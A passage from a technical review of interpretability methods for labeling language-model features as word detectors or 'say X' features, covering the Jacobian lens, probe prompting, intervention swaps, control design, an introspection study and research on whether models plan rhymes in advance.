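The profiles in *ADAG* cover only five candidate tokens per prompt. Direct logit effects cover the whole vocabulary but ignore the layers between a feature and the output. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) account for those layers with a Jacobian lens. The lens uses a matrix, J, that estimates how a change in one layer affects the final layer on average. They calculate J from gradients on 1,000 passages, averaging over effects at the same position and all later ones.

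Applied to a feature's decoder vector, the lens replaces the direct effect on a token with an average effect:

average effect = token's unembedding · (J × decoder)

The direct effect is the special case in which J leaves the decoder unchanged. This approximation is reasonable near the output but poor earlier in the model. *Query Lens* (Lee, Bang and colleagues, 2026) also adds effects that pass through later parts of the model and interprets the feature's encoder side.

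Gurnee and colleagues compared the Jacobian lens with the logit lens, which reads the residual stream using only the unembedding vectors, on six sets of prompts. On each prompt, the model had to work out a known word that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. The Jacobian lens was better at finding that word on all six sets, although its advantage was small on two. On one prompt, it showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" in successive layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the logit lens showed unrelated fragments such as "vah" in the earlier of these layers. On two-step questions, removing the directions found by the Jacobian lens also changed the model's output about twice as much as removing those found by the logit lens.

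The Jacobian lens is worse than the logit lens at predicting the next token. A LessWrong post, *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, reports that the Jacobian lens ranked the model's top next token lower at all 11 layers tested. Gurnee and colleagues also found it worse at this task in most of Claude's layers, so the GPT-2 result doesn't contradict their finding about intermediate words. But the two lenses agreed in Claude's last few layers, while the Jacobian lens still did worse in GPT-2's.

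For middle-layer features, the Jacobian lens should give a better list of promoted words than direct logit effects do, but the evidence is indirect because the comparison used the model's whole residual stream, not the decoder vectors of graph nodes. In about the first third of the model, the lens produces mostly noise. It also works only with single tokens, so "photosynthesis" appears as "phot". Gurnee and colleagues found that only a small fraction of sparse autoencoder features line up well with the lens's words, so many features would still lack a readable list. Another LessWrong post, *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, describes the lens as "a straightforward upgrade to the logit lens" but as unlikely to reveal much about how the model computes what the lens shows.

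A word's presence on the lens's list doesn't by itself justify a "say" label. When Claude completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, but the model outputs "8". Replacing "spider" with "ant" in those layers changes the output to "6". A feature that promotes "spider" here supplies a fact for the next step, and labeling it "say spider" would wrongly suggest that the model was about to output the word. Gurnee and colleagues also tested versions of the lens that count effects only at the current position or only at later ones. Comparing the two for a single feature could help show whether it promotes a word immediately or makes it available for later use.

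## Tests of labels by intervention

Gradients and lists of promoted tokens predict a feature's effect on the output, and an intervention tests that prediction. Each intervention typically requires another run of the model, as *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out, so testing every feature in a large graph takes a lot of compute.

### What an intervention can settle

If the label "say Austin" is right, raising the feature's activation should make "Austin" more likely, and lowering it should make "Austin" less likely. A feature that detects Texas can also promote "Austin" on a question about capitals, but on a question about governors it should promote the name of a Texas governor. Testing the feature on a single prompt may therefore not be enough to tell which label is right.

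Changing a feature's activation directly tests only the feature's effects, because it bypasses the encoder, which determines when the feature is active. To test what activates the feature, a researcher has to change the text and check whether its activation changes.

The output score of Arad and colleagues is a direct test of a "say" label. They gave Gemma 2 the neutral opening "In my experience," and added ten times the highest activation in the layer to one feature's activation. They then looked at the feature's 20 most promoted tokens, took whichever one the model now ranked highest, and calculated:

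P = (1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability

output score = P after the change − P before it

About 60% of features scored below 0.01, so even this large push did little to promote the tokens on their lists. Even a high score doesn't confirm that a feature promotes the top word on its list. One layer-18 feature scored 0.215, and its list consists mostly of forms of "contact". But when the researchers increased the feature's activation, the model repeatedly wrote "lenses", which is further down the same list. The feature seems to detect "contact" and promote a word that often follows it, so "say contact" would be the wrong label.

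The result can also depend on whether the researcher raises a feature or removes it. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of chatbot personas, found in a preliminary check that removing one feature rarely changed the behavior tied to it. The study attributes this to other features, some at other tokens, that carry the same information. The researchers pushed features up and down instead. If removing a single "say X" feature leaves X as likely as before, that is only weak evidence against the label.

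The strength of an intervention also matters, because a test at one strength could support a label that a test at another strength would contradict. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, studied a feature in the small model Qwen3-1.7B whose activating contexts suggested the label "AI self-disclaimer". Without any intervention, the model disclaimed in 87.5% of its answers to questions about its identity. Pushing the model strongly along the feature's decoder vector eliminated the disclaimers, although the label implied that they would become more common. At half that strength, the model often wrote like a contemplative philosopher, but only a minority of those answers were fully coherent. A feature in Gemma-2-2B showed the same pattern more clearly.

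### Sorting features with probe prompts

Birardi (2025), in *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, labels features by how they behave on a handful of prompts closely related to the one being traced. The first version, from November 2025, had no interventions. A revision in June 2026, written with Gonçalo Paulo, added more than 44,000 intervention runs. The method has five steps:

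1. Build an attribution graph for a prompt such as "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". Keep the features that account for 95% of the total influence, usually 200 to 700 of them.
2. Have a language model list the concepts involved and write four or five related prompts, called probes. For a question about Delaware, these include "The capital city of Delaware is Dover" and "A state in the United States is Delaware".
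3. Record where each feature is most active in each probe, and how sharply its activation peaks.
4. Use fixed thresholds to give the feature one of four roles, and name it after the words at or near its peaks.
5. Merge features that have the same role and name into a supernode.

The method tries the rules for the four roles in this order and stops at the first match:

| Role | Main conditions | Example |
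|---|---|---|
| Word detector | Peaks on a single word, in at least 80% of probes | A layer-0 feature for "iPhone" |
| "Say X" | Peaks on function words; layer 7 or later | "Say (founder)", layer 11 |
| Relationship | Activation is spread over much of the prompt | "(Capital) related", layer 7 |
| Concept detector | Layer 3 or earlier, or peaks mostly on content words | A layer-4 feature for the painter Edward Hopper and his *Nighthawks* |

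The method uses a list of 87 function words, such as "is", "the" and "of". It labels a feature "say X" only if the feature's highest activation on a function word exceeds its highest on a content word by at least half of its overall maximum, and its peaks fall on function words with a confidence of at least 0.90. To find X, the method searches for the nearest content word within seven tokens of the peak, looking forward from "is" and backward from "of".

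None of these conditions uses the feature's logit effects, so a feature that suppresses "Austin" could be named "Say (Austin)", as with labels based on following tokens. The layer condition also rules out "say" labels before layer 7, so the method can't provide evidence that those layers have no "say" features.

The X in a "say X" label can be imprecise. For example, the label "Say (founder)" doesn't distinguish between activity before a founder's name and activity before the word "founder". On the prompt "The company that makes Oracle Database was founded by", the feature's activation is 22.4 at "by", where a founder's name should come next. The label comes from much weaker peaks on the probes, where the activation is about 3 at "is" in phrases such as "is called the founder".

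The exact thresholds seem to matter little, since moving any of the four main ones by 10% changed the role assigned to at most 1.5% of features. This shows that the rules sort features consistently, but not that the labels are correct.

### A feature that looked like a detector of "is"

Probe prompts are most useful when one prompt supports several labels. In Birardi's example, a layer-20 feature is active at the final "is" of "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". From that prompt alone, someone could reasonably label the feature a detector of the word "is".

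The probes use "is" in different contexts, such as before the name of a city or state and in a definition that continues with "the capital city". The layer-20 feature peaked on "is" in these contexts, but its highest activation, 63.31, came before "capital". A plain detector of "is" should respond to the word whatever comes next. The method named the layer-20 feature "Say (capital)" and used the label "is" for the plain detectors in layer 0 of the same circuit.

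The encoder has no access to the word that follows, so the feature must be responding to earlier text that makes "capital" likely. In the definition, that text could be the description of a city as the "seat of government". The probes therefore rule out the simplest detection label.

But they don't show that the feature promotes "capital". On the Dallas prompt, the next word should be "Austin", not "capital". The feature might promote the word "capital", promote the names of capitals like Lindsey and colleagues' "say a capital" group, or pass on to later features the information that the question is about capitals. Raising its activation on a neutral prompt and comparing the logits of "capital", "Austin" and "Sacramento" would help distinguish these possibilities.

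Birardi and Paulo's comparison of the Dallas graph with one for Oakland, where the answer is Sacramento, shows the same ambiguity. Fifteen features in both graphs are labeled "Say (Austin)" in one and "Say (Sacramento)" in the other. A feature's direct logit effects are the same on every prompt, so these features may promote capitals in general, or they may be active only where a capital comes next. In either case, the city in the label comes from the prompt and not from the feature.

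### Swapping one answer for another

To test the labels, Birardi and Paulo tried to make Gemma-2-2B-it, the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B, answer as if the prompt were about something else. In one example, they prompted the model for the capital of the state containing Fort Wayne (Indianapolis). They multiplied the activations of the Indiana groups by −2 and added Minnesota groups from another graph at 20 times their usual strength. The model then began its answer with "St", as in St. Paul. These interventions let the attention patterns change, unlike Anthropic's constrained patching.

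They did this for four kinds of question. A swap succeeded if the new answer appeared in the model's continuation, and partial matches such as "Mark" for "Mark Zuckerberg" counted. They compared the labeled groups with two kinds of control:

- Matched random features were equal in number to the labeled ones and had the same distribution across layers, but came from outside all the labeled groups.
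- High-influence features were the most influential ones in the graph, added until their total influence equaled that of the labeled groups.

| Question | Labeled groups | Matched random features | High-influence features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Author of the book featuring a character | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Founder of the company behind a product | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
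| First name of a painting's painter | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

In the last two rows, the comparisons with high-influence features used somewhat different results, with the labeled groups scoring 50.0% and 16.1%. The difference for paintings was not statistically significant.

The success rates for labeled groups are the best of several attempts. Each question has an input (the city), a middle step (the state) and an answer (the capital). For each pair, the researchers tried changing all seven combinations of these parts, adjusted the strength of the change and kept the best result. When they changed all three parts at the standard strength, only 31.4% of the capital swaps succeeded.

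The result for random features is the best of three sets, also with adjusted strengths, but the result for high-influence features comes from only one set. Extra attempts still can't explain most of the gap, because changing only the state and capital groups, at the standard strength, succeeded on 43.6% of pairs. The random-feature control also has an unexplained discrepancy. One table gives its success rate on capitals as 4.6% before any adjustment, and choosing the best attempt should not have reduced this to 0.7%. Both figures are far below the rate for labeled groups.

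High influence in the graph was a poor guide to which features could change the answer. In swaps from other companies to Facebook, the ten most influential features did not produce Mark Zuckerberg's name at any strength tested, while the full set of 67 sometimes did. Testing a single feature could easily have missed the full set's effect.

The failed swaps also reveal some inaccurate labels. When the researchers changed only the company groups to move from Windows to Oculus, "Rift" became the most likely next word at one point, with a probability of about 55%. They concluded that groups labeled as the company represented its product. In another swap, raising the Kansas groups produced "Hutchinson", a city in Kansas, instead of the capital, Topeka. The label "Kansas" was roughly right, but the features didn't carry enough information to produce the capital.

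### What the swaps leave open

If detection features carry a concept to later steps, changing the middle step should change the answer. If "say" features produce the answer, changing the answer groups alone should often be enough. Birardi and Paulo report the success rate for each part of the question:

| Groups changed | State capitals | Book authors | Company founders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input only | 8.3% | 8.9% | 0.8% |
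| Middle step only | 24.1% | 63.3% | 9.1% |
| Answer only | 19.8% | 10.0% | 16.7% |
| Middle step and answer | 43.6% | 66.7% | 34.1% |
| All three | 31.5% | 5.6% | 23.5% |

The books give the clearest result. Changing only the book groups made the model name the new author on 63.3% of pairs, so these groups must carry information that later parts of the model use to find the author. This resembles the earlier swap from Texas to California. Changing only the author groups worked on just 10.0% of pairs. Adding the character groups to the swap usually made it fail, perhaps because their features represent what the model has read, and the prompt still contains the original character.

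These figures can't confirm the distinction between detection features and "say" features, because each part of the question can include both. "Texas" and "Say (Texas)" both count as the state, and the results don't separate the four roles. If all the "say" labels for states were wrong and those features detected the state instead, the success rates would be the same.

As with the supernodes of Patel and colleagues, a better test would also measure the probability of the word "Texas". It would change the "Texas" and "Say (Texas)" groups separately, using the same number of features and the same total change for each. If the labels are right, raising "Say (Texas)" should mainly increase the probability of "Texas", while raising "Texas" should mainly affect what the model infers from the state.

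### The comparison with human labels

The Dallas graph was the only one in the study with a public set of human-made groups, so Birardi and Paulo used it to compare human and automatic labels. They started from questions about the 49 other states and tried to make the model answer "Austin":

| Features used to promote "Austin" | Successful swaps, out of 49 | Average number of features raised |
|---|---|---|
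| Automatic groups | 40 | 96.5 |
| Human groups | 38 | 4.0 |
| 100 most influential features | 6 | 100 |
| 200 most influential features | 1 | 200 |
| Human groups with their labels shuffled | 0 | 3.4 |

A difference of two states is too small to favor either kind of label, and both did far better than influence alone. But the human groups needed only about one twenty-fourth as many features and worked at lower strengths (a median multiplier of 2.0, compared with 4.1). A person reading the graph would learn more from four features that can redirect the answer than from nearly a hundred, many of which may be unnecessary.

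In every row, the features to suppress in the original state were chosen using the automatic labels, so the human labels were tested only on the Austin side. The result also covers just one target. As in the larger experiment, an intervention could combine groups that detect Texas with groups that say "Austin", so the result doesn't show whether people were better at distinguishing the two kinds.

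In an earlier version of the experiment, the success rate of the control, the 200 most influential features, depended heavily on how the features were grouped. They succeeded for 82% of states when the automatic labels were used to choose among the seven combinations, but for 2% when used as a single set. The labels may have helped by leaving out features that interfered, but seven attempts also give more chances to succeed than one.

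### What a control has to match

Making the original answer disappear is much easier than producing a chosen new one. In the tests on state capitals, matched random features removed the original answer in 83.4% of cases, compared with 92.8% for labeled groups. For the other three kinds of question, the random features removed it more often than the labeled groups did. If switching off a "say Austin" group makes "Austin" disappear, the disruption alone could be the cause. A specific replacement is better evidence. For example, when *ADAG* removed a capital-city group, the answer changed from "Austin" to "Texas".

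Controls also need to match the size of the disturbance. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that the model filled some recipes and repair instructions with placeholder text when they suppressed three features together, but not when they suppressed any one of them alone. To check whether the size of the change caused the damage, they used random directions that distorted the residual stream by the same amount. By their strict test, placeholder text appeared in 7 of 72 answers with the three features suppressed, compared with 6 of 2,400 with random directions. The random directions still reduced the variety of the model's vocabulary by about a third.

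It also matters whether the random features are active on the prompt. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) compared selected features with random active ones on multiple-choice questions, intervening at three positions. At one position, the random features changed the margin between answers by 0.237, and the selected features changed it by 0.154. After adjustment for the size and context of the intervention, the selected features had a clear advantage at only one position.

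Comparing a "say X" feature with a random feature, even a carefully matched one, can show that the label names the right concept. But the likely mistake is confusing a feature that promotes X with one that detects or suppresses it, and a random feature doesn't test for that. The best comparison is therefore a feature in a nearby layer that is active in similar contexts but has a different proposed role. Shuffling the human labels in the Dallas experiment came closer to this, since it kept the same features and changed only their names. But swapping "Texas" with "Say (Austin)" tests the word and the role at the same time.

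### "Yes" and "No" features in a study of introspection

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tests how far direct logit effects can be trusted. The researchers added a vector for a concept such as "bread" to the residual stream of Gemma3-27B, a 62-layer open model from Google. They then asked Gemma whether it detected an injected thought, and another model judged the answer. In the standard setup, Gemma reported an injection on some of the trials that had one and on none of the trials that didn't.

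To find the features behind these reports, they scored transcoder features by how strongly each one favored "Yes" over "No":

score = activation × decoder · (unembedding of "Yes" − unembedding of "No")

The researchers took the 200 features with the highest scores and the 200 with the lowest. Someone who saw only these scores would probably label the first set "say Yes" and the second "say No". The researchers tested each set in two ways, using 100 concepts with ten trials each. In runs with an injection, they set the features to their values from runs without one, and in runs without an injection, they did the reverse.

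| Features | Injection present, features reset | No injection, features given their injected values |
|---|---|---|
| 200 that most promote "Yes" | No meaningful change in detection | Detection stays near zero |
| 200 that most promote "No" | Detection falls from 39.5% to 10.1% | Detection rises to at most 25.1% |

Ablating features that promote "No" made the model say "No" more often, because ablation here meant resetting the features rather than setting them to zero. These features tend to be most active when there is no injection, and an injection suppresses them. Resetting them turned them back on, which restored the default answer. The researchers call them gates because they have to switch off before the model can report an injection.

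"Say No" is a reasonable label for the most important gate, in layer 45, because text and logits both support it. Claude Opus 4.5, shown only the gate's activating contexts, described it as detecting tokens that come before emphatic "no" responses, as in "can't say no" and "A resounding NO". The gate's decoder favors "No" over "Yes", and the reset experiment supports this effect for the set of gates as a whole.

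The result for the "Yes" features is harder to interpret. The experiment measured whether the model reported an injection, not the logit of "Yes", so these features could raise that logit by too little to change the answer. Resetting a feature also has an effect only if the injection changed its activation. A feature that promotes "Yes" equally with and without an injection would therefore appear to have no effect, even if it does so strongly. The experiment shows that this set of features doesn't explain why the model reports an injection, although their scores suggest that they should. It doesn't prove that "say Yes" is a false description of what their decoders do.

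The features that start the process would be hard to find from their effects on "Yes" and "No". The researchers instead looked for features that become more active as the injection gets stronger and whose decoder vectors point against the gates' encoder vectors. They call these evidence carriers. One is active on geological terms and responds when the injected concept is "granite". Its text-based label describes the input correctly but doesn't show that the feature helps switch off a "No" gate.

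Removing all the carriers for the layer-45 gate roughly doubled its activation. Each carrier has very little effect by itself. Reducing detection from 38.6% to 13.8% required resetting about 441,000 carriers, whereas fewer than 200 gates had a larger effect. Some carriers look like "say Yes" features because they have labels such as "tokens immediately preceding 'yes'", but in this circuit they act at least partly by weakening "say No" features. A list of promoted tokens doesn't show this effect.

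## Planned words and words about to be said

The difference between detecting a word and promoting it matters most when a feature for the word is active well before the word appears. Some researchers take such features as evidence that a model plans what it will write. In the best-known example, "rabbit" features are active at the end of one line of a poem, and the word "rabbit" ends the next line.

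### Three readings of a "rabbit" feature

Under the detection reading, the feature is active because the text relates to rabbits, and later layers use it as information about the subject. Under the target reading, the feature represents "rabbit" as a word to write later and helps determine the words leading up to it. Under the "say rabbit" reading, the feature promotes "rabbit" as the next token.

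Someone could reasonably label the feature "rabbit" in all three cases, but the readings lead to different expectations:

| Reading | Where the feature is active | Direct logit effect there | Result of raising it at the line break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Wherever the text concerns rabbits | No strong push toward "rabbit" | The line may turn to rabbits but needn't end with the word |
| Target | Before the line begins, though no rabbit has appeared | Too weak to make "rabbit" the next token | The line ends with "rabbit", and the earlier words lead up to it |
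| "Say rabbit" | Just before "rabbit" | Strong push toward "rabbit" | "Rabbit" comes immediately |

A feature's position and direct logit effect can rule out the "say rabbit" reading. They are less useful for separating a target from a detector, since both kinds of feature can be active at the line break without promoting "rabbit" there. To tell those two apart, a researcher has to change the feature's activation and let the model write the rest of the line.

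The readings describe what a feature does at one position on one prompt, so a feature that recognizes the word "rabbit" in ordinary prose could still serve as a target in a poem.

### The couplet in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They had expected the model to improvise, picking a word that fit both the rhyme and the subject only when it reached the end of the line.

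The attribution graph for "rabbit" leads back to the line break before the second line. Features on the word "it" activate features for the rhyming sound, which activate features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit". These candidate features have positive edges to "say rabbit" features at the last position, which promote the word "rabbit".

The researchers tested where the candidate features matter by suppressing the "rabbit" and "habit" features and adding a "green" feature from another poem, one token position at a time. This changed the final word only when done at the line break, the only place in the prompt where the candidate features are active.

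The "rabbit" features also affect the words before the rhyme. In the graph for "like", they promote a group of features that are active before comparisons such as "like a". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", which has no comparison.

They also injected "rabbit" and "green" features into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended the line with the injected word 70% of the time. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", for example, the model wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". The line no longer rhymes, but it leads naturally to "green".

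These results are hard to reconcile with the "say rabbit" reading. A feature that strongly promoted its word as the next token should have put "green" at the start of the line. One published line from the "rabbit" injection ends with "a timid hare", which suggests that the feature represents the animal as well as the word.

The detection reading is harder to dismiss because the first line mentions a carrot, and carrots suggest rabbits. The "green" feature would also look like a detector, since its activating contexts contain the word "green" in many settings, including misspellings. The better evidence for a target is that the rhyme features activate "rabbit" together with "habit", which has little to do with carrots, and that changing these features changes how the line ends.

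Lindsey and colleagues found planned-word features in only about half of the poems they investigated. They suggest that the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) may have missed some of these features or that the model may not always plan.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) studied the same couplet with Claude Opus 4.6 in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They trained one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. The description of the activation at the line break repeatedly mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", turned the original and edited descriptions back into activations, and added the difference between them to the model at the line break.

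When the edit was strong enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, as in "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The edit worked about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd. The experiment shows that information at the line break can influence the rhyme in a newer model, but it doesn't distinguish a target from a detector, because the edit changed the poem's subject along with the rhyme. The original description also wrongly listed "rabbit" as the final token before the line break, and a reader who trusted that detail would choose the detection reading.

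### Planning for "an accountant"

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* sets two conditions for planning. In forward planning, a representation causes the model to produce a specific word or concept later than the next token. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to write a context that suits that word.

In "The capital of Texas is Austin", an "Austin" feature might be active at "Texas" and cause the model to write "Austin" two tokens later. This would only be forward planning, because the model would write "is" whether or not it had worked out the capital. The forward condition excludes features that only promote the next token, and the backward condition excludes features that supply a fact without affecting the words that lead up to it.

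The study tested these conditions on five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, using prompts where the next word depends on the one after it:

| Choice the model faces | Planned word | Correct next word | Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a" or "an" | accountant | an | "Someone who handles financial records is" |
| "is" or "are" | 1 | is | A story in which four of five dogs leave, ending in "Now there" |
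| "el" or "la" | pulpo (octopus) | el | A Spanish description of a sea animal with eight tentacles |

On the first task, which had 458 examples, every model chose "a" more than 80% of the time when it was correct, but only the 14-billion-parameter model did as well on "an". The two smallest models always chose "a". Small models could also work out the number of dogs and still write "there are 1 dog", so lack of knowledge doesn't explain every failure.

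In a typical graph from the largest of the five models, features for "accountant" are active on the word "is". They activate features that promote the start of "accountant", which in turn activate features that promote "an". Someone labeling features by the tokens they promote would call the second group "say acc", even though the next word is "an".

To find such features automatically, the study selects those that are active at the last position and either promote the planned word or its beginning, or have the word in at least five of their ten strongest activating contexts. A detector of text about accountants and a "say accountant" feature would both qualify, so meeting these criteria doesn't show which kind a feature is.

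The interventions are more informative. Setting the selected features to zero made the models worse at predicting "an". Multiplying the features by five on prompts that a model had got wrong made "an" much more likely. Neither change had much effect on prompts that called for "a", the more common article. Multiplying random active features by five didn't help.

A feature for "accountant" could raise the logit of "an" directly, without planning, if its decoder resembled the vector for "an". To check this, the researchers repeated the interventions with all other features frozen. The effects were much weaker, and boosting the feature hurt as often as it helped. Most of the influence on "an" must therefore pass through later features.

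When the researchers boosted the same features in the middle of simple children's stories, the models often wrote the planned word but seldom put "a" or "an" before it. The features determine the article only where the prompt already calls for one. Elsewhere they look more like ordinary "say accountant" features.

Another objection is that a model might treat "an accountant" as a single unit. According to the study, this is much less plausible for "is 1", where similar interventions also worked. The Spanish task was less successful because few planned-word features were active. Chinese puts a measure word between a number and a noun. In ten Chinese prompts, swapping one planned noun's features for another's changed the measure word to the expected one in up to 52% of cases. Freezing later features roughly halved the effect, so some of the influence on the measure word was direct.

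### A rhyme without a planned line

The evidence for planning was weaker when the Qwen-3 models wrote couplets. The 14-billion-parameter model produced an exact rhyme for about 60% of 985 first lines. In its graphs, features for the rhyming sound are active at the end of the first line. Near the end of the second line, other features detect that the line is almost over and cause the model to attend back to that sound. When the researchers increased the activation of these detection features early in the line, the larger models produced the rhyme more than two tokens too soon.

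The researchers then suppressed the sound features at the end of the first line and added features for a different rhyme. The larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which meets the condition for forward planning. However, the features could just as well detect the sound of the word the model has just read, which the model then retrieves when it produces a rhyme.

If the model were planning backward, the steered second lines should have led into the new rhyme better than the original lines did. To test this, the researchers removed the last word from the original and steered lines and had the model complete each one while still steering it toward the new rhyme. It produced that rhyme about equally often from either line. Steering had changed the wording, at least in the larger models, but hadn't made the line a better lead-up to the new rhyme. A change in the intermediate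 words is therefore not enough to show backward planning.

A few graphs did contain features that promoted a specific word before it was due, such as a "say night" feature active before "in the night". The researchers boosted these features in stories and checked whether the output contained the word, stayed coherent and adapted the preceding words to fit. At most 10% of outputs met all three conditions. The researchers suggest that such features may be used to plan short phrases, but are unsure of their role.

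### Where other open models hold the rhyme

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, found more widespread signs of planning with a method that doesn't require a transcoder. They took the average difference in activations between first lines with one rhyme and first lines with another, and added it to the model's activations at a single token. They tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

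Adding the difference at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in every model. Adding it at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. So not every model has a rhyme plan at the line break. The line break was the only place for the plan in Haiku, but not in these two Gemma models.

To test for backward planning, Maar and colleagues gave each model the second lines it had written, without the first line or the last word, and asked it to supply the missing word. Every model supplied a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, although the prompt no longer contained a line to rhyme with. When the second lines had been written under steering toward a new rhyme, the models supplied that rhyme at similar rates.

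This result may not contradict the couplet results for Qwen-3, because the two tests measure different things. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* kept pushing the model toward the new rhyme while it finished the line, and a strong push could hide a small difference between the lines. Maar and colleagues removed both the push and the first line, so their test is more sensitive to hints in the second line. But some of those hints may come from the subject, because first lines that end in "night" or "light" probably share subjects, and the average difference could include those subjects as well as the sound.

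In the question-answering experiments, steering a question about an eye toward "heart" made the models use "a" more often and "an" less often before they reached the noun. Similar pairs gave the same pattern in all 23 models. This shows that steering shifts the choice of article, which is an easier standard to meet than choosing "an" correctly.

A sparse autoencoder feature at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B is active on words that rhyme with "night", which suggests a detector. Its position in couplets with that rhyme suggests a different reading, because it is also active on the line break after the first line but not on the one after the second, when the rhyme is complete. In another couplet, whose first line ended in "weep", the researchers steered at the line break using the difference between this feature's decoder vector and that of an "-eep" feature. The model switched to the "-ight" rhyme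 in 832 of 1,000 attempts.

A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B is not noticeably active on the line break, and steering there doesn't work. This match between where the feature is active and where steering works is good evidence that the Gemma feature represents a planned word.

However, the target seems to be a sound more than a word. When Maar and colleagues tried to make the line end specifically in "light" or "night", the probability changed by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma 3 27B. If the same holds for other rhymes, a label such as "rabbit" would be too specific for a feature at the line break in these models.

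*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) shows why finding a future rhyme inside a model isn't enough. Ma and Rui trained linear probes to predict the rhyming word from activations at the line break. In the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models, the probes did clearly better there than at the start of the second line. They then replaced the activation at the line break with one from a poem with a different rhyme.

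Only Gemma-3-27B relied on the line break to choose the rhyme. When the activation there was replaced at layer 33 with the one from another poem, the model used the other poem's rhyme 63% of the time, averaged over five pairs of prompts. In the other models, including Llama-3.1-70B, the effect was close to zero, and the rhyme continued to depend on the last word of the first line. In Gemma-3-27B, that word stopped affecting the rhyme at around layer 30, just as the line break began to affect it. Ma and Rui traced most of this transfer from the word to the line break to five attention heads.

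These results agree with Maar and colleagues' results for Gemma-3-27B and most other models. But Ma and Rui measured only the final rhyme, so their test can't show whether the rhyme shaped the rest of the line.

### Features chosen by the tokens they promote

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, use two criteria that correspond closely to a direct logit effect and an effect on later text:

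- Future-token encoding: a word that the model will write later is among the tokens that the feature's decoder promotes most.
- Precursor influence: suppressing the feature changes the next token, changes at least one token between it and the future word, and removes the future word from the output.

A feature that meets both conditions is a planning feature. If a feature promotes the future word but matters only immediately before that word, they call this improvisation. They give no verdict when the future word is already in the prompt or when the intervention produces nonsense.

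Instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit" for the carrot couplet. No feature met both criteria. The features that promote "habit" affected the output only at the final position, which fits the "say habit" reading. Other features in the circuit were active on sound fragments and on words expressing compulsion, such as "had to grab". Nainani and colleagues suggest that these cues combined late to produce "habit".

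The researchers also applied the criteria to 60 short programming tasks that the model had solved. They could classify 24 of them, 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation. In one task, the model sorts a list by the second value in each pair, which requires the index "1" near the end of the command. A layer-0 feature on the word "sorted" promotes "1" more than any other token. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket early and left out the instruction to use the second value.

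The intervention shows that this feature matters to the program, but is weaker evidence that it represents a future "1", because promoted tokens mean little in such an early layer. The feature might simply detect "sorted" and help the model work out what kind of command to write. In another task, the supposed plan for a "2" in a formula starts with a layer-0 feature on the word "find", early in the prompt. Nainani and colleagues acknowledge that some features passed both tests even though only one of their ten most promoted tokens appeared later and the other nine seemed unrelated.

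The same criterion can also miss a plan. In Haiku, the "rabbit" features at the line break act partly by activating "say rabbit" features later. A feature that worked only indirectly like this might not have "rabbit" among its own promoted tokens, so it would fail the test for future-token encoding.

In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) repeated Haiku's position test on four small open models with up to 2.6 billion parameters. No attribution-graph software that runs on consumer hardware was available for the CLTs, so Jacopin searched for features whose decoders pointed toward rhyming words. Jacopin acknowledges that this search favors "say X" features over features that hold a future word.

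The prompts ended just before the rhyme. Jacopin suppressed the features for the expected rhyme and injected one for a different rhyme, at each token in turn. Of 444 combinations of prompt and new rhyme, 247 had a detectable effect, and in all of these the effect was greatest at the final token. Random features also tended to promote their own top tokens most at that position, though far less strongly. So an intervention that works at only one position may just show where a decoder vector affects the output most directly.

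The result was clearest when the models had a whole line to write and Jacopin injected a rhyming word's feature at the line break, as Lindsey and colleagues had done with "green". In 703 of 720 samples, the injected word became the first word of the new line, and the rhyme at the end didn't change. This is what the "say X" reading predicts and the opposite of what happened in Haiku.

The features might have been the wrong ones for finding a plan. To check this, Jacopin replaced the entire residual stream at the line break, in every layer, with the one from a matching poem that had a different rhyme. The new rhyme appeared in only 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. The small models therefore don't seem to keep the rhyme at the line break in any form, which agrees with what Ma and Rui found for all but one of their models.

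The choice of features may still have hidden an earlier influence. Maar and colleagues could change the rhyme by intervening at the last word of the first line, even in models with as few as 1 billion parameters, whereas Jacopin's features had no effect at any of the earlier tokens. Some of the models and poems differed, but so did what the researchers injected. Maar and colleagues injected the difference between lines with different rhymes, while Jacopin injected vectors that promote particular words. If the model stores a rhyme as a sound and turns it into a word only at the end, a search based on promoted words will mostly find features that act at that final step.

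## How one-sided labels mislead a chain of steps

A one-sided label can look reasonable on its own and still give a false account once someone reads it as part of a chain. The following example is invented. A model completes "The language spoken in the country containing Lyon is" with "French", and the pruned attribution graph has six features:

| Feature | Active on | Passages that activate it most | What it does |
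|---|---|---|---|
| "Lyon" | "Lyon" | Mentions of the city | Activates "France"; most promotes "nais", as in "Lyonnais" |
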